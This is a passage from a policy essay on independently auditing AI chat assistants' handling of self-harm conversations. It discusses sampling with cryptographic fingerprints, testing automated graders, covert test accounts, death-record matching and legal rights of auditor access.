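Even with names removed, a conversation about a divorce, an illness and a job in a small town may identify someone. Auditors should therefore read conversations inside the developer's secure systems and take away only the totals. In their copyright suit against OpenAI, news publishers obtained a court order for a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, despite the company's privacy objections. An audit of self-harm failures would need a tiny fraction of that number and would not require transferring any text.

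The auditor also has to prevent the developer from removing bad conversations from the sample. Before the auditor picks conversations at random, the developer could hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete list of conversations, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later removed a conversation or otherwise changed the list. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the developer had left conversations out when making the list, so the auditor would also need to check how conversations get onto it.

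#### Letting software read first

An automated grader could do most of the reading, but clinicians would still have to check a random sample of the conversations it passed. If they read 1,000 of those and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%, three times the specimen's limit. To get the bound below the limit, they would have to read more than 3,000 without finding a failure, which would remove much of the privacy benefit.

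Testing the grader on known failures is more efficient, because nobody would have to read thousands of ordinary private chats. Clinicians could write 300 conversations with harmful responses, or use ones that users had donated. If the grader missed three, the auditor could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 2.6% of failures like these. Real failures may be subtler than the examples, however, and the grader could miss more of them. A sensible audit would use both methods and add every newly discovered kind of failure to the test set.

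#### Testing the app from outside

Auditors could also hold simulated conversations through ordinary accounts. This exposes no one's private messages and tests the app as people use it, including its banners and safety features. It can also show whether the developer counts at-risk conversations correctly. If auditors held 500 conversations expressing explicit suicidal intent and the developer's records included only 400 of them, the published denominator would be missing about a fifth of such cases.

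The developer should know that such tests happen but not which accounts are involved, so that it can't treat those accounts differently. Someone independent would need to be able to identify a test quickly, so that it never leads to an emergency call or takes a crisis worker away from a real person. Like other simulations, these tests can supplement a random sample of real conversations but not replace it.

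#### Records of deaths

Checking a limit on deaths would require much more sensitive data than checking a limit on responses. A national statistics agency could match coded account details with death records and return only totals for large groups, so the developer would never learn who had died and the agency would never see a conversation. But many accounts lack a verified name or date of birth, so matching errors could easily be larger than the effects being measured. This is another reason to set the enforceable limit on harmful responses and use studies of deaths to decide whether that limit is strict enough.

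#### Who gets access

Auditors need a legal right of access, because a developer that invites an auditor can also withdraw the invitation. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large online platforms, and a similar right could cover samples of assistants' conversations. American investigators can compel companies to hand over documents. In October 2026 the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each about security incidents and safeguards (Zweifel-Keegan). Such investigations can uncover what a company knew, but they happen after something has gone wrong. A target needs an auditor who has regular access and is chosen by a regulator, even if the developer pays.
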